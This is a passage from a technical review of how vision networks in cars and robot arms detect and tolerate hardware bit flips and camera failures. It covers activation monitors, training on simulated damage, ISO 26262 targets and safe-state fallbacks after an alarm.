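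In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of silent corruptions that the monitor found. For the last column, the monitor also had to identify correctly whether the fault was in the image or the memory.

| Network and images | Layers monitored | Precision, recall | Precision, recall with the correct source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 2 of 75 | 92.0%, 96.8% | 92.1%, 96.4% |
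| SSD, KITTI | 2 of 39 | 92.1%, 98.2% | 94.6%, 97.7% |
| RetinaNet, KITTI | 2 of 71 | 95.9%, 98.9% | 96.6%, 97.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 of 53 | 96.7%, 99.5% | 97.6%, 99.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 3 of 5 | 95.0%, 98.8% | 96.8%, 99.0% |

One monitored layer generally has to be near the end of the network, because a memory fault does not affect the layers before it. Another should be in the first half, which shows image faults but not memory faults in later layers. Monitoring added 0.3 to 1.6% to the computing time of the object detectors, 10.7% to that of ResNet-50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet. The increase was larger for these two classifiers because they do much less computation per image, so the same few sums take up a larger share of the time.

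The monitor's precision would be far lower on the road, because nearly all of a car's frames are fault-free, whereas faulty runs outnumbered fault-free ones by about two to one in the test data. Geissler and colleagues report true negative rates of 99.6 to 99.8%, which means false alarms on 0.2 to 0.4% of fault-free runs. Even at 0.2%, a camera recording 30 frames per second would trigger a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

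A car can't brake at every alarm if one comes every 17 seconds, but it can process the suspicious frame again, which takes very little extra computation at this rate. If the alarm disappears, the cause was probably a transient bit flip in an activation. If it persists, the computer can reload the weights and process the frame once more. If the alarm still persists, the image is suspect or the alarm was false. Nobody has tested this sequence with the monitor.

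The only image faults it tested were noise, blur and loss of contrast. A frozen frame would go undetected, because it produces the same normal activations as when it was first captured.

### Training on simulated camera failures

The Florence group that produced the catalogue of camera failures later looked for ways to make classifiers tolerate them. Both experiments used pictures of traffic signs from Germany, Belgium and Italy, three classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2), and 13 kinds of failure in 103 settings, 48 of which represent rain, ice, condensation and dirt.

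Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, combined classifiers' answers without changing how the classifiers were trained. A small additional classifier made the final decision from the results for three frames of the same sign. On undamaged Italian signs, the best single classifier was right 96.0% of the time, and the best combinations over three frames were right every time. On German signs, three frames also gave 100% accuracy with blur, dead pixels, chromatic aberration and missing demosaicing, even though the failure affected all three frames. Extreme brightness, noise, ice and broken lenses remained difficult. Adding more classifiers sometimes made the result worse, because one wrong answer could make the final decision wrong.

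(The three Belgian frames come from different cameras at the same moment, so that test amounts to three cameras failing in the same way at once. A car would more often have one bad camera and two good ones.)

A year later, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, added damaged pictures to the training set. Accuracy improved even on undamaged pictures:

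| Traffic signs | Undamaged test pictures | Errors after ordinary training | Errors after training with failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 12,570 | 82 (99.4% accuracy) | 0 (100%) |
| Belgian | 2,505 | 7 (99.7%) | 3 (99.9%) |
| Italian | 1,159 | 46 (96.0%) | 9 (99.2%) |

Accuracy rose to almost 100% on images with banding, black pixels, rain or missing demosaicing. The largest improvement was on noisy images. InceptionV3 fell to 12.5% on noisy German signs, no better than guessing among eight classes, whereas the newly trained classifiers stayed above 90% up to an even higher noise level. Ice could still reduce accuracy on Italian signs to 89.4%, because it sometimes covered much of the sign, and very bright images of Italian and Belgian signs remained a problem.

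Two features of the design may make the new training look better than it is. The training set contained all 103 settings used in the test, including the 15 broken-lens patterns, but a stone hitting a real lens would make a new pattern. The training set was also 104 times as large, and both versions went through their training sets ten times, so the gain on undamaged pictures could be due partly to longer training.

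The evidence on unfamiliar failures comes from a further test with MobileNetV2 on Italian signs. The team trained 13 versions, each on undamaged pictures plus a single kind of failure, and tested each version on all 13. Training on dirt raised the worst accuracy with dirt from 74% to 96%. For nearly every failure, the best preparation was that same failure. Condensation was the exception, since training on broken lenses helped more than training on condensation did. Some tolerance thus carries over to failures absent from training, but not enough to rely on. Atif and colleagues conclude that the training set has to include many kinds. They did not train on twelve kinds and test on the thirteenth, which would be closer to the position of a manufacturer whose list is missing one. (Retraining against stuck channels in the FAT experiments likewise worked best when the simulated fault matched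 the real one.)

The group next planned to build a failure detector that would discard any picture too damaged for the classifier. Developers could train such a detector on labelled faults like those from *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, although the images in that dataset simulate those from a spacecraft's camera.

### Training with a camera missing

Training for a lost camera barely helped the car networks in RoboBEV, but it worked much better on a robot arm. Suh and colleagues trained the model π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the samples. The simulated arm had a scene camera facing the table and another on its wrist. With the scene camera blacked out, the ordinary model completed 22% of its tasks and the retrained one completed 94.7%. One likely reason the training helped the arm more is that its wrist camera captures many of the same objects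 as the scene camera, whereas a car's remaining cameras mostly point at other parts of the street.

Frozen pictures remained harder to handle. Training on black frames raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53%, and with a frozen wrist camera from 0 to 30%, but an old picture still misleads a model trained to work without one. If a frame counter detected the freeze and the software then substituted black frames, success with the frozen scene camera might rise to about 95%, because the retrained model would receive the input it was trained on. Suh and colleagues did not test this combination.

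They did test a substitute that needs no retraining. It replaces the faulty camera's picture inside the network with the average internal representation of normal training pictures. When the scene camera produced only black frames, the substitute raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%. But the arm also moved other objects by more than 2 centimetres in 13.3% of attempts, up from 6.7%, possibly because black frames make the arm move less, while the average representation makes it move as though the camera were working.

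The success rate alone would not have shown this, nor much of the difference between black and frozen frames. When the wrist camera failed at the start, the ordinary model succeeded in 21.3% of attempts with black frames and in none with frozen frames. The arm pressed on something with a force of more than 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36% of the attempts with frozen frames and in none with black frames.

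Sensors other than cameras can also help. The versions described so far also received the arm's current position and grip. When the wrist camera's image went black after the gripper had closed, a version trained with this information dropped the object in 4% of attempts, and one trained without it dropped the object in 28.7%. On a real arm, when the scene camera's image was black, the model succeeded in nine of ten trials with the position data and in none without it. When the wrist camera's image was black, the model failed every trial with or without the position data.

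### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 assigns each safety function an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, depending on how severe the possible harm is, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For random hardware faults at level D, the strictest, it sets three numerical targets:

- Of all faults in the safety-related hardware, weighted by how often they occur, at least 99% must be harmless on their own or covered by a safeguard. The target is 97% at level C and 90% at level B.
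- Of the remaining faults, which are dangerous only in combination with another, at least 90% must not stay hidden. A broken watchdog is an example, since it harms nobody until the software hangs.
- Dangerous failures must stay below 10 per billion hours. Li and colleagues apply this limit to soft errors in the whole chip, of which the part that runs the network gets only a share.

The percentages are lenient towards neural networks, because most flips do no harm anyway. If 2% of the faults change the output, the hardware already reaches 98% with no safeguard at all, and a range check that catches 92.5% of the harmful ones raises this to 99.85%. (Whether an assessor would count a flip as harmless because a network happened to tolerate it in tests is another matter.)

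The absolute limit is harder to meet. The detector with 25 million weights in the earlier neutron example had about 165,000 bit flips per billion hours in unprotected memory. If 1.5 to 4.2% of them silently corrupt the output, the detector would produce 2,500 to 6,900 corrupted outputs per billion hours. A 50-fold improvement, the best that Ranger achieved, would still leave 50 to 140, though not all of these would endanger anyone. Error-correcting memory is therefore hard to avoid, with range limits as protection against the errors it misses.

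The standard also requires the car to detect a fault and reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm. In the example of the frozen image with a van 30 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h had 1.3 seconds before it could no longer stop. If the counter check takes 0.1 seconds, the decision 0.1 seconds and the brakes 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, 0.8 seconds remain. Restarting a computer that needs a minute to boot would take too long, although it may be a good repair once the car is parked.

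### After the alarm

Ferreira (2024) surveys safety monitors for learned perception and describes their purpose as keeping the system in an acceptable state despite faults. Which states are acceptable depends on which parts of the system still work.

If a radar or lidar covers the same area, the car can keep driving with that sensor, preferably using software trained for it alone, as the RoboBEV test with black camera images suggested. But a lidar can't tell what color a traffic light is, so the car may have to give up some functions.

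A car can compensate for a shorter or less reliable view by slowing down. Under hard braking, it needs 4.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with 12.1 metres from 50 km/h. Slowing down helps when a fault such as moderate blur makes the detector miss distant objects, but it helps much less when the car has no view ahead.

Stopping is the last resort, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. The car therefore needs enough working sensors, or enough stored information about the road, to reach the hard shoulder. Handing over to the driver also takes time. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in the meantime. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but it should keep its gripper closed, because a gripper that needs power to hold its load would drop it if the power were cut.

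Few tests cover this last step. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor for perception with a camera and a lidar and tests it on a model car in a laboratory. The evaluation is qualitative, so it gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms. Most other experiments end when the monitor raises an alarm or the network produces its output, so they do not show whether the car would have stopped in time.
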